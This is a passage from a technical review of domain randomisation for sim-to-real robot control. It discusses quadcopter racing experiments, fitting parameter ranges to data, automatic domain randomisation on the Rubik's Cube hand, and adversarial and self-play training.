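6. Compare its performance on the nominal plant with its performance on held-out plants, sensor conditions and delays, then revise the ranges.

The second step needs little equipment. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters of a 44-gram quadcopter mainly with an infrared sensor, a scale and a few aggressive manoeuvres. The table gives the parameters' nominal values and the ranges the team then used in training.

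| Quantity | Source of the nominal value | Training range |
|---|---|---|
| Motor lag (50 ms) | Infrared sensor that counted propeller turns in flight | ±20% |
| Thrust and torque | One motor at a time, on a scale with a rotating arm | ±20% |
| Moments of inertia | Unequal motor commands for about half a second in flight, then a fit to the recorded rotation | ±20% |
| Mass | 44 g with propeller guards | ±10% |
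| Centre of gravity | Assumed central | ±1 cm |
| Measured tilt | Assumed correct | ±15° |
| Delay in sensing and communication | Fixed at 8 ms | None |

A range that looks small in absolute units can be large relative to the drone's dimensions. The model places the motors about 3.5 cm from the drone's centre lines, so moving the centre of gravity by 1 cm changes their leverage by 28%.

The ranges in step 3 have to cover changes during service as well as measurement errors. Fitting propeller guards to this drone raises its mass by only 10%, but it raises the moment of inertia in roll by 83% and nearly doubles the moment of inertia in yaw. A range of ±20% around the bare drone's values would therefore not include the drone with guards. If operators will add and remove parts, the engineer needs either a nominal model for each configuration or ranges in which mass and inertia rise together.

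Delay is easy to leave out of the list because many simulators have none. Lee explains that the simulated physics often pauses until the policy returns its command, so computation takes no simulated time. A real robot keeps moving while its computer works. Lee advises engineers to measure the total delay from sensor to actuator and how much it varies, and to reproduce both in simulation. A filter that smooths measurements on the real robot belongs in the simulator too, because it adds lag. The simulator also needs to reproduce the motors' limits. The torque an electric motor can deliver usually falls as it spins faster, so a policy trained with full torque at every speed may learn movements that the motor cannot perform.

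Step 4 matters because most programs draw each parameter independently. Lee warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons, and *DROPO* (2022) notes that physically impossible ones can make the simulator itself unstable. If the strength of each of a drone's four motors varies independently by up to 50%, some draws will pair a motor at about 150% strength with one at about 50%, a mismatch unlikely on any drone in working order. A draining battery weakens all four motors together, so it would be more realistic to draw one shared factor and then a factor with a narrower range for each motor. But the individual ranges still need to be wide enough to cover real drones. As noted earlier, the scheme for the general racing policy worked this way and apparently excluded the real 3-inch drone.

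### What width did to the racing drones

Ferede and colleagues measured the effect of range width on two real drones. On the 3-inch drone, as described earlier, the specialist trained without randomisation failed and the 10% specialist did best. They repeated the experiment on the 5-inch drone, which has nearly twice the thrust-to-weight ratio. Each policy again made three real flights, and the table gives the spread of results.

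| Policy | Crash rate, simulated 5-inch | Gates, simulated 5-inch | Gates, real 5-inch | Reward, real 5-inch | Crash rate, simulated 3-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 0% | 2.0% | 59–60 | 8–13 | 11–17 | 100% |
| Specialist, 10% | 1.5% | 58 | 46–47 | 72–73 | 100% |
| Specialist, 20% | 0.3% | 58 | 48–49 | 71 | 100% |
| Specialist, 30% | 0.1% | 48 | 41–42 | 63 | 100% |
| General | 1.2% | 53 | 46 | 61–62 | 5.4% |

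On both drones, nearly all the benefit came from the first 10% of randomisation. Wider ranges mostly made the specialists slower. The real 5-inch drone averaged about 8.7 m/s with the 10% policy and 7.0 m/s with the 30% policy. In simulation, wider ranges also cut the specialists' crash rate on their own drone from 2.0% to 0.1%, which matters more than speed for most machines that do not race.

The general policy trained on far wider ranges than the 30% specialist, yet on the 5-inch drone it flew faster and passed more gates. Width alone evidently does not determine how cautious a policy becomes. On the 3-inch drone the general policy passed fewer gates than the specialist, and the experiment does not show why the results differed between the two drones.

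The specialists' failure on each other's drone is easier to explain. Even at 30%, the training ranges for the two drones do not overlap in thrust or in how strongly the motors pitch the craft. The gap in thrust is narrow, with the 3-inch drone's range ending at 18.6 and the 5-inch drone's beginning at 19.0. Ferede and colleagues attribute the crashes to this lack of overlap. However, they tested no drone of intermediate size, so it is unclear whether performance drops sharply at the edge of a range or declines gradually beyond it.

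Randomisation did not cause all of the lost speed. The theoretical best lap for the 5-inch model takes 1.07 seconds, while the fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. When Ferede and colleagues required the theoretical solution to pass through the centre of each gate, its lap time rose to 1.53 seconds. The reward encouraged the policies to fly near the centres, so it probably caused most of the gap in simulation. An engineer who finds a policy too slow should check the reward before narrowing the randomisation ranges.

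These flights took place indoors, where an external camera system supplied accurate positions. They tested robustness to errors in the model of the drone much more severely than robustness to errors in its sensors.

### MonoRace

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory at Delft University of Technology, describes a drone that located itself without the external cameras, using one onboard camera and an inertial sensor. In April 2025 it won the main event of an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi, two laps of an 11-gate indoor track. It then won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. Its fastest completion time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 km/h.

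The simulator had 30 randomised parameters. Even if each range had a 95% chance of containing the true value, and these chances were independent, all 30 ranges would contain their true values only about 21% of the time. A real plant will therefore often have at least one parameter outside its range, and the policy has to tolerate that.

The team trained six networks for the competition and named each after its fastest real completion time, so M16's fastest run took about 16 seconds. The table gives some of the training ranges, as percentages above and below the nominal value.

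| Network | Thrust | Roll and pitch strength | Top motor speed | Motor lag | Gate opening in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 15% | 45% | 15% | 30% | 0.55 m (two gates 0.45 m) |
| M17 | 40% | 40% | 33% | 50% | 0.45 m |
| M18 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0.50 m |
| M19 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.45 m |
| M22 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.40 m |
| M23 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 55% | 0.40 m |

The fastest network had the narrowest randomisation ranges for thrust, top motor speed and lag, while the most reliable, M23, had the widest. M23 completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development work or hardware. M17, which won the main event, completed five of its seven flights. M16 flew the tournament final, but neither it nor its human opponent recorded a finishing time.

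This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the randomisation ranges on speed, because the team also changed other parts of the training. The two slowest networks earned no additional reward for progress faster than 10 m/s, and they trained with the smallest gate openings. Either change would make a policy more cautious.

The team also ran each network 100 times in simulation with every parameter varied by 30%. Average completion times agreed closely with the real ones, but crash rates did not. All six networks succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated runs, so the simulation gave almost no indication that M23 would be the safest choice.

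The simulator did not properly model the real drone's errors in estimating its position. Hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, after which it gave wildly wrong readings, and both of M17's crashes happened this way. A badly routed camera cable also caused interference that corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten flights, two of which ended in crashes. Randomising thrust and drag in the simulator, however widely, would not reproduce these failures.

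The team dealt with them outside the policy. When the measured acceleration differed too much from the model's prediction, the drone used the prediction instead. M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and three of three with it, though confidence intervals on such small numbers would overlap widely. Training with narrow gate openings probably helped too. The policy had learned to fly through a 0.4-metre opening and the real gates were 1.5 metres wide, which left room for errors in its estimated position. Engineers who cannot model a sensor error may still be able to allow for it by making the training task stricter than the real one.

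Bahnam and colleagues present M16's fastest run as evidence that heavy randomisation gives robustness beyond the design conditions, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The forces, turning moments and motor speeds in that run mostly stayed within 30% of the model's predictions, and the drone still flew stably though they sometimes went further. However, the 30% limits were used only in the evaluation, and M16 had trained with 45–50% on most of the parameters that govern turning. Its training ranges were narrower only for thrust, top motor speed and a few other quantities. The simulator also varied parameters for the whole flight, and an error that lasts that long is harder to survive than a brief excursion.

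### Is there a right percentage?

Gräfe and colleagues recommend randomising mass, inertia, motor behaviour and thrust by ±10–20%. They reached this figure by training hover controllers with the ranges in the first table multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then measuring how far the real drone strayed from its target.

| Controller | Mean distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|
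| Learned, no randomisation | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| Learned, half ranges | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| Learned, full ranges | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| Learned, 1.5 times the ranges | 71 mm | 0.055 |
| Conventional PID controller | 28 mm | 0.023 |

Both too little and too much randomisation reduced accuracy, and the widest ranges also made the motor commands nearly three times as uneven as the full ranges. With little randomisation, most of the error was vertical. Gräfe and colleagues suspect the cause was a slight mismatch in mass or thrust, which adding a constant to the motor commands might have corrected more simply. The conventional controller supplied with the drone (last row), used with its standard settings, was the most accurate.

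Without randomisation, this drone missed its target but stayed level and stable, whereas the racing drones failed altogether. Hovering is a more forgiving task, and Gräfe and colleagues suggest that a controller that controls only the drone's attitude may need little or no randomisation. Air resistance and propeller effects are harder to model at racing speeds, and the Delft team randomised most parameters by 40–50%. The percentage should depend on how wrong the model is likely to be, so the advice of 10–20% suits a carefully measured drone flying fairly slowly and shouldn't be copied to other machines.

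Covering the test conditions does not guarantee a better policy either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three learning algorithms on simulated robots. PPO learns only from its current policy's experience, SAC also reuses older experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the plant and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four widths of randomisation. The narrowest varied mass by up to 15% in each direction, and the widest varied it from 0.5 to 1.8 times its nominal value. They also varied damping, actuator strength, friction and the length of the robot's links.

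Hamed and colleagues tested the policies on 15 plants close to the nominal one and 15 further from it. The two widest training ranges contained all the more distant plants, yet policies trained on them did not consistently beat policies trained on narrower ranges. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the narrowest ranges gave strong results even though the distant plants lay outside them. No algorithm had a consistent advantage.

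Dilution may be part of the explanation. When five parameters are drawn independently and uniformly from the widest ranges, only about one draw in 600 falls inside the narrowest ranges on every parameter, so the policy gets very little training on plants near the nominal one. One remedy is to widen the ranges gradually as the policy improves, which is among the ways of generating harder training conditions.

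The evidence from Hamed and colleagues is limited because it all comes from one simulator and the transfer results are for the best of several training runs. A typical run may do worse. The practical advice also depends on whether training is measured by simulated experience or by time. PPO needed more simulated experience than the other two algorithms but often produced a good policy sooner, because it trained on 2,048 simulated robots at once. An engineer who wants to compare several range widths may care more about training time than about the amount of experience.

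### Randomising a conventional controller

Engineers can use the same random plants to tune a controller whose structure they derived by hand. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) tuned a geometric controller this way, which steers a quadcopter through nested feedback loops for position and attitude. It has eight gains to tune, compared with more than 275,000 parameters in their learned policy.

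Kunapuli and colleagues mainly object that earlier comparisons favoured learned policies. Researchers trained these policies on the exact task and often showed them the path ahead, but compared them with a geometric controller tuned by hand while the vehicle hovered. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, practice flights and knowledge of the path, they performed similarly. The learned policy recovered faster from a large initial error, but the geometric controller settled closer to the path.

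They then trained the learned policy and tuned the geometric controller with mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio varying by 0%, 20% or 40%, and tested every version on 1,000 simulated plants within 20% of nominal. As the range widened, the learned policy's typical position error fell from 12.4 cm to 11.9 cm and then 11.3 cm. The geometric controller's error was 16.3 cm at 0%, 16.1 cm at 20% and 21.6 cm at 40%. The widest range hurt only the geometric controller, apparently because its eight gains leave little scope to suit very different plants at once.

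The policy trained without randomisation did surprisingly well in this test, given how badly the equivalent policies flew on the real racing drones. The test changed only three properties from training, whereas a real drone differs from its simulated model in many ways at once, including some that the simulator doesn't model. A simulated test of range width can therefore make randomisation look less necessary than it is.

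### The case for a better model

Engineers who favour careful modelling object that wide ranges are often a poor substitute for a simulator that includes the right effects. Another test by Kunapuli and colleagues supports this objection. They trained one policy on a drone whose motors responded instantly and without limits, then tested it with realistic motor lag and saturation. It scored 2.9 out of a possible 15 and was typically 86 cm from its target. A policy trained with those motor effects scored 13.1 and was typically 16 cm away, a larger difference than widening the ranges had ever made.

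The first policy had learned to switch its commands between extremes, which real motors cannot follow. The geometric controller scored 12.7 when tuned without the motor effects and 12.6 when tuned with them, so its score hardly depended on modelling them. But Kunapuli and colleagues did not train a policy with wide randomisation ranges and simulated motors that respond instantly, so we can't tell from their experiment whether randomisation could have compensated for leaving out the motor effects.

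In a 2018 project cited by He and Xu, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. They first had to improve the model of its actuators, and then randomised what remained uncertain. A year later, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the actuator equations in a simulator with a neural network. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real ANYmal robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall.

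The same problem still appears with current tools. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, on 4,096 simulated copies at once. The simulator varied friction, mass and other properties by 5–20% and pushed the robot at random, but policies had significant difficulty on the real machine until the team added a neural-network model of the actuators. These reports are consistent with the earlier walking-robot result, in which a heavily randomised policy stopped moving when the robot's joints became springy, a condition missing from its training.

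When a robot's load changes a lot, both narrow and wide randomisation ranges cause problems. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a legged robot carrying 15 kg collapsed backwards soon after starting because its policy, trained on narrow ranges, could not produce enough torque to hold the load up. The same policy slipped and fell in roughly half of the scenarios because it pushed too aggressively against the ground. Policies trained on wide ranges tended to be overly conservative. No single width worked well for this robot, which is one reason to consider a policy that adapts.

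### Fitting the ranges to data

Supporters of randomisation can reply that the engineer need not guess. Offline domain randomisation fits the distribution of simulated plants to records of the real one, collected before training. Let $P_\phi$ be a distribution with adjustable settings $\phi$, such as the centre and width of each range. Each record contains a state $x_i$, a command $u_i$ and the state $x_i'$ that followed. A maximum-likelihood fit chooses

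$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_\phi}\left[\,p(x_i' \mid x_i, u_i, \theta)\,\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability that a simulated plant with parameters $\theta$ would move from $x_i$ to $x_i'$. A distribution centred on the wrong plants scores badly because it makes the recorded movements unlikely. One that is too wide also loses, because it spends much of its probability on plants that would have moved differently.

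*DROPO* was an early method of this kind and needs only a modest amount of data. The experiments used records from a half-trained policy, from random pushes of a sliding puck, and from a person guiding a robot arm by hand. When the data were generated from a known distribution of parameters, the method recovered that distribution accurately. Its developers still chose by hand which parameters to vary.

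In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2026) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the distribution fitted by such methods converges in probability to the true dynamics as the data grow. They also prove a stronger result, almost sure convergence, under an additional condition on how smoothly the simulator responds to its parameters.

One of the conditions is identifiability, meaning that different parameters must lead to different data. A quadcopter model can easily violate this because acceleration depends on thrust divided by mass, so acceleration records cannot distinguish a drone that is 10% heavier from one whose motors are about 9% weaker. Treating the ratio as one parameter, as in the racing simulators, solves this problem. Convergence to the true dynamics also requires a simulator that can reproduce them. If the simulator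 does not model motor lag, more data will not correct the omission.

If the fitted distribution converges on one true plant, the ranges shrink towards zero and training approaches nominal design again. That is fine for a plant that never changes, but a drone's battery drains and its propellers wear, so the engineer has to collect data across those conditions or deliberately widen the ranges. A safety requirement usually covers more than the theorem does, since the theorem concerns how well the fitted distribution matches the plant that produced the data.

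He and Xu describe other ways to use real experience. SimOpt repeatedly adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones. BayRn searches for the distribution whose policies score best on the real robot. This targets performance directly but requires running unproven policies on hardware. DrEureka has a language model propose both the reward and the ranges, and the method matched human-designed configurations. He and Xu consider it an open question whether engineers can delegate safety-critical choices this way.

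The two approaches overlap, since supporters of better models still randomise what they cannot measure, and fitting ranges to data is itself a form of modelling. For a safety-critical controller, it makes sense to model lag, delay and actuator limits explicitly, because a policy can easily come to depend on their absence, and then to fit or set ranges for the remaining uncertainty. Kunapuli and colleagues' results suggest that omitting one of these effects can do more damage than setting a range to the wrong percentage.

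### Recognising bad ranges

The pattern of a controller's failures in the real world helps show whether the randomisation ranges are too narrow, too wide or on the wrong quantity. Poor performance alone is less informative because it could result from any of these problems.

| Observation | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Good in simulation, failure on the very plant the model describes | Ranges too narrow, or an effect missing from the model | Add modest ranges first; if that fails, look for the missing effect |
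| Sharp drop in simulated performance just beyond the edge of a range | Range too narrow for any plant that may lie there | Widen that range, or measure the quantity better |
| Slow or timid behaviour on the nominal plant, in simulation as well as in reality | Ranges too wide, or an overcautious reward | Narrow the ranges whose values are best known; check the reward |
| Wider ranges lower performance even on plants that the old ranges covered | Too wide, or too little training | Train for longer, then try narrower ranges |
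| Steady error in one direction, such as hovering too low | Wrong nominal value | Measure again or add a correction |
| Real failures continue however wide the ranges become | Wrong quantity | Find what the failures have in common, such as hard turns or a corrupted camera image |
| The simulator becomes unstable on some draws | Impossible combinations | Link the parameters that change together |

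An engineer can check the proposed ranges without training a controller, by recording a real manoeuvre, replaying the same commands on several thousand simulated plants drawn from those ranges, and seeing whether the real movement stays within the spread of the simulated ones. Gräfe and colleagues made this comparison with 4,096 simulated drones whose parameters were within 2% of the measured values. Their model captured the real behaviour for about 200 milliseconds, then drifted from it, with larger errors in vertical speed.

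If the real movement falls outside the spread, the engineer can widen one parameter at a time to see which makes the spread cover it. If none does, the simulator is probably missing something. If the spread is many times wider than the variation between repeated real flights, and the plant will not change much in service, the ranges are probably too wide. The replay has to be short, because without feedback even a small error grows with time, and for an unstable plant it grows exponentially. It should also include the most demanding manoeuvres the controller will perform, since a model that predicts gentle flight well may predict a hard turn badly.

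## Generating harder challenges during training

Even with well-chosen parameter ranges, a policy may rarely practise the situations most likely to cause an accident. If a plant is dangerous only when three parameters each fall in the worst tenth of their range, independent draws produce it about once in a thousand runs. Emergencies are also rare in recordings of real traffic. A designer can deliberately make training harder, either with a fixed recipe or with a program that adjusts the challenge as the policy improves.

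### Rare emergencies in traffic

*Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies* (Hart, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Dresden, covers vehicle following and obstacle avoidance. In both tasks, policies that learned from natural driving data, or from training environments modelled on natural conditions, performed poorly in extreme situations. Hart calls this problem the curse of rarity and addressed it by generating synthetic challenges that were more dangerous.

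In vehicle following, the policy sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and acceleration, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, generated the leading car's speed $v$ with a random process:

$$dv = k(\mu - v)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

with $k = 0.132$ per second, $\mu = 7.5$ m/s and $\sigma = 3.847$ in matching units. The first term pulls the speed back towards 7.5 m/s, and the second adds random shocks. They then cut off speeds below zero or above 16.6 m/s. With these values, the leader stands still for roughly a sixth of the time. Its speed typically changes by about 1.2 m/s within a tenth of a second, which is sharper than full braking on a dry road. The team chose the parameters to reflect real drivers, but over such short intervals this leader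 is far more erratic than any real car.

The trained follower had no collisions in simulation with either artificial leaders or ones recorded in Naples. When the leader braked as hard as possible to a standstill, the follower stopped safely with a peak deceleration of about 5 m/s². *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that policies trained on real driving could collide in safety-critical situations, while the one trained on random processes had no accidents even under full braking.

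In this comparison, a collision can be attributed to the training data only if both cars can brake equally hard, and Hart and colleagues point out that many earlier learned models could not brake fully at all. The full-braking test is also milder than it sounds. At 15 m/s the follower aims for a gap of 24.5 m, and if it keeps that gap and reacts at once, braking at about 3 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. A car cutting in a few metres ahead would be a harder test, but the 2021 training environment never produced one because every run began 120 m behind the same leader.

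*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (Hart and Okhrin, 2022) defines a scenario's collision risk as the fraction of 121 simulated combinations of thrust and turning, each held constant, that end in a collision. Hart and Okhrin built a pool of 5 million scenarios with one to three obstacles, from which they could draw any mixture of risks. They trained 21 agents on different mixtures and tested them all on the same 2,000 scenarios, spread evenly over the risk levels. Agents that had trained with more high-risk scenarios and more obstacles did better.

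A baseline agent trained among five randomly moving obstacles passed only about 70–75% of the tests. To see why, Hart and Okhrin examined 64,000 random starting positions. About 36% carried no risk, and in another 24% all 121 constant manoeuvres ended in a collision. By this measure, the agent could learn much about avoiding obstacles from only about 40% of random starts. The measure is imperfect because an agent that changes its manoeuvre midway may avoid a collision that no constant manoeuvre can.

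Hart and Okhrin got worse results when they trained agents only on scenarios with a risk above 0.8, or within any other narrow band, than when they trained on the whole range. They recommend covering every level of risk while strongly favouring the high ones. Harder training also improved results for a simulated wheeled robot and a 320-metre tanker, and *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) later used high-risk training with ten obstacles.

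However, the baseline differed in reward and episode length as well as level of risk, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty. The agents also had no destination, so one that swerved far away from every obstacle would have earned a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether harder training made the agents too cautious to be useful.

### Automatic domain randomisation

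Hart and Okhrin fixed the mixture of challenges before training. Automatic domain randomisation, or ADR, lets the mixture grow with the policy's ability. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced it at OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. Set every parameter to a single value, calibrated on the real plant where possible, so that all the ranges start with zero width.
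2. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random. Fix the parameter at that edge and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy on this plant and record how many goals it achieves.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that edge, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the edge outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
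5. Between these tests, train the policy on plants drawn from the full current ranges, and repeat.

To measure how far $d$ ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use the average logarithm of their widths, which they call entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper edges of range $i$. An increase of 0.69 means that the ranges have doubled in width on (geometric) average.

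Each test sets only one parameter to the limit of its range. Plants with several extreme parameters appear only by chance, so the policy can pass every test and still fail on them. Gain and phase margins can also miss the effect of combined changes, because each margin varies gain or phase alone.

The fairest evidence for ADR comes from a task in which a robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times in a row. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for just under 14 days with the same settings, one using manually chosen ranges and the other using ADR. In simulation, the policy with manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the ADR policy averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the ADR policy 13.3. A longer and larger ADR run, with ranges at least twice as wide on average as the manual ones, averaged 32.0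 on the real hand.

Manually chosen ranges also went out of date. An older policy averaged 18.8 successes when the team first tested it, but only 4.0 when they retested it after modifying the hand. The older ranges had apparently suited the hand as it was before, and would have needed retuning.

Widening the ranges gradually helped in its own right. Akkaya and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges as wide as those ADR had reached at various stages. These policies learned more slowly than those trained with ADR, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned.

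### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI's best-known use of ADR was to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. It trained for several months on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. The test consisted of 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

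| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Mean successful moves | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months, narrower ranges | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
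| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), reports success rates of 60% and 20% for the cube with built-in sensors. The 20% rate represents two successes in ten trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. A policy that completes 43 moves 20% of the time must succeed at each move about 96% of the time, if failures are independent. That reliability was remarkable for such a task in 2019 but far below what a safety-critical controller needs.

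The team also tested the hand under disturbances that were not part of its training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, though it performed below its best. The team did not count successes, so this is only weak evidence of generalisation. The policy also had some experience of disturbances with no simple pattern, because the simulator had included ones generated by random neural networks. The policy had a memory, so part of its tolerance may have come from adapting during the trial rather than from the wide training ranges alone.

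Training the hand took 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines running at once. Around 2021, Isaac Gym moved both physics and learning onto one graphics processor, and He and Xu report that this sped up training by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Other groups then brought dexterous manipulation and four-legged parkour from simulation to real robots.

### Widening under a success constraint

ADR spends many runs on its edge tests. According to Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, the original version used about half of its training time there, which biases the policy towards extreme plants. Their alternative, DORAEMON, treats the widening as a constrained optimisation. If $\nu$ is the distribution of simulated plants, $\mathcal{H}$ its entropy and $G$ the policy's overall success rate on it, the problem is

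$$\max_{\pi,\,\nu} \; \mathcal{H}(\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi,\nu) \ge \alpha.$$

The designer has to define success, for instance as pushing a box to within a few centimetres of its target, and choose the required success rate $\alpha$. The program alternates between training the policy on the current distribution and searching for a wider, nearby distribution on which the policy would still succeed at a rate of at least $\alpha$.

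It estimates success on a candidate distribution by reweighting runs it already has. Suppose 80% of current plants are easy and 20% are hard, and the policy succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 85% overall. A candidate with 60% easy and 40% hard plants gives each easy run a weight of 0.75 and each hard run a weight of 2. The estimated success rate is then 75%, so the candidate is just acceptable if $\alpha = 0.75$. These estimates can be too optimistic, so the success rate may fall below $\alpha$ after a change. A backup step then moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, usually a narrower one. Tiboni and colleagues found this step crucial for recovering lost performance.

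In the paper's simulated tests, DORAEMON solved tasks over a wider range of plants than the other methods and needed fewer runs than ADR. One of its policies also worked on a real seven-joint arm that had to push a box of unknown weight and balance. However, the constraint applies to an average, so the policy in the example above meets it while failing on more than half of the hard plants. A safety engineer would have to check each region of the distribution separately.

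Some uncertainties differ too much in kind to widen together from the start of training. Backlash, the looseness between gears, changes the form of the equations, whereas an error in mass changes only a number. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) therefore adds one source of uncertainty at each stage until the simulator contains them all. A penalty discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered in earlier stages, so that the policy does not forget what it learned in them. Throughout training, a conventional controller designed for the nominal model supplies a baseline command, and the policy learns only a correction to it.

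Yonezawa and colleagues applied the method to vibration in a simulated car powertrain and report better robustness than alternatives that lacked some of these components. The designer still chooses which uncertainties to include and their order. The baseline controller makes the approach easier to trust than learning from scratch, although the learned correction can invalidate any stability margins the baseline had alone.

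### Training against an opponent

Widening a range does not help much if the danger lies in the timing of disturbances. Adversarial training deals with this by letting a second program choose them. The controller $\pi$ and the opponent $\nu$ play a game in which one maximises the total reward and the other minimises it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x_t, u_t)\right], \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t), \quad d_t = \nu(x_t), \quad |d_t| \le D.$$

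Here $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, for example a push on a robot's body, and $D$ is the largest one permitted. Training usually alternates between improving the opponent while the controller stays fixed and improving the controller against the new opponent. He and Xu classify this method as a relative of EPOpt, since both train on bad outcomes rather than average ones.

An opponent that chooses the disturbances can push a plant much further off target than random disturbances usually do. Suppose that feedback leaves 90% of any deviation after each step, so $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + d_t$, where $d_t$ is a push between $-D$ and $D$. Independent random pushes produce deviations with a standard deviation of about $1.3D$. An opponent that always pushes as hard as it can in the same direction drives the deviation towards $10D$, which random pushes would almost never do. If the controller responds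 by correcting harder, so that only half of each deviation remains after each step, the same opponent can drive the deviation only towards $2D$. In a more complicated plant, the next opponent might time its pushes so that the stronger correction overshoots.

A controller trained against a single opponent may learn to handle only that opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* found that new opponents could easily exploit policies trained this way, and recommended training against several. Engineers can also train a new opponent against the finished controller, which is essentially how Shi and colleagues made the ANYmal robot fall.

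### Does adversarial training damage robots?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, object that protection against the worst case can make ordinary behaviour less safe. They studied networks that learn from labelled examples to steer a carrier robot using camera images or laser scans. Adversarial training replaces each example $x_i$, with correct answer $y_i$, by the nearby input $\tilde{x}$ on which the network $f$ does worst:

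$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \tilde{x} - x_i\rVert < \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(y_i, f(\tilde{x})\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the error. Lechner and colleagues generalised this so that a designer can protect whole regions of inputs.

A controller's errors can follow three patterns. A transient error affects an isolated input and may last only one frame. A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers slightly to the left. A conditional error affects one region of inputs, such as a particular kind of corridor. An accuracy score is a poor guide to how well a robot drives, because a brief error may do no harm while a smaller one that persists can steer the robot into a wall.

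They prove that, after training with protected regions, the average error inside those regions is no larger than the average error outside them. They argue that training therefore tends to create conditional errors, especially near the boundaries of the protected regions. In their experiments, networks with ordinary training drove the real robot best, though carefully designed input patterns could make them crash. Networks with certified protection were immune to those patterns but drove significantly worse, and their driving deteriorated further as the protection became stricter.

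The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The theorem compares errors inside and outside the protected regions of the same network, so it does not by itself show that the outside errors are larger than under ordinary training. That conclusion needs further assumptions, such as that distant examples do not influence each other. The study also concerns small changes to sensor inputs in supervised learning. A walking policy trained against pushes faces a different kind of disturbance, so the objection may not apply to it.

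Later results are mixed. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods on three robot-learning tasks. The methods improved the trade-off slightly, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by about an order of magnitude. Shi and colleagues, however, used the attacks they had found on ANYmal to make the original walking policy more robust. Adversarial training therefore seems more promising for physical disturbances than for camera images, where the opponent can exploit changes that no real scene is likely to produce. In either case, an engineer should compare the trained controller with an ordinary one under normal conditions before accepting it.

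### Self-play in traffic

In self-play, copies of the policy provide the challenges. For example, every car in a simulated town might use the same network, so each has to deal with traffic created by the others, and that traffic improves as the policy does. Unlike an adversary, the other cars are driving to their own destinations and gain nothing from a collision. Their interactions produce unscripted merges, near misses and blocked junctions.

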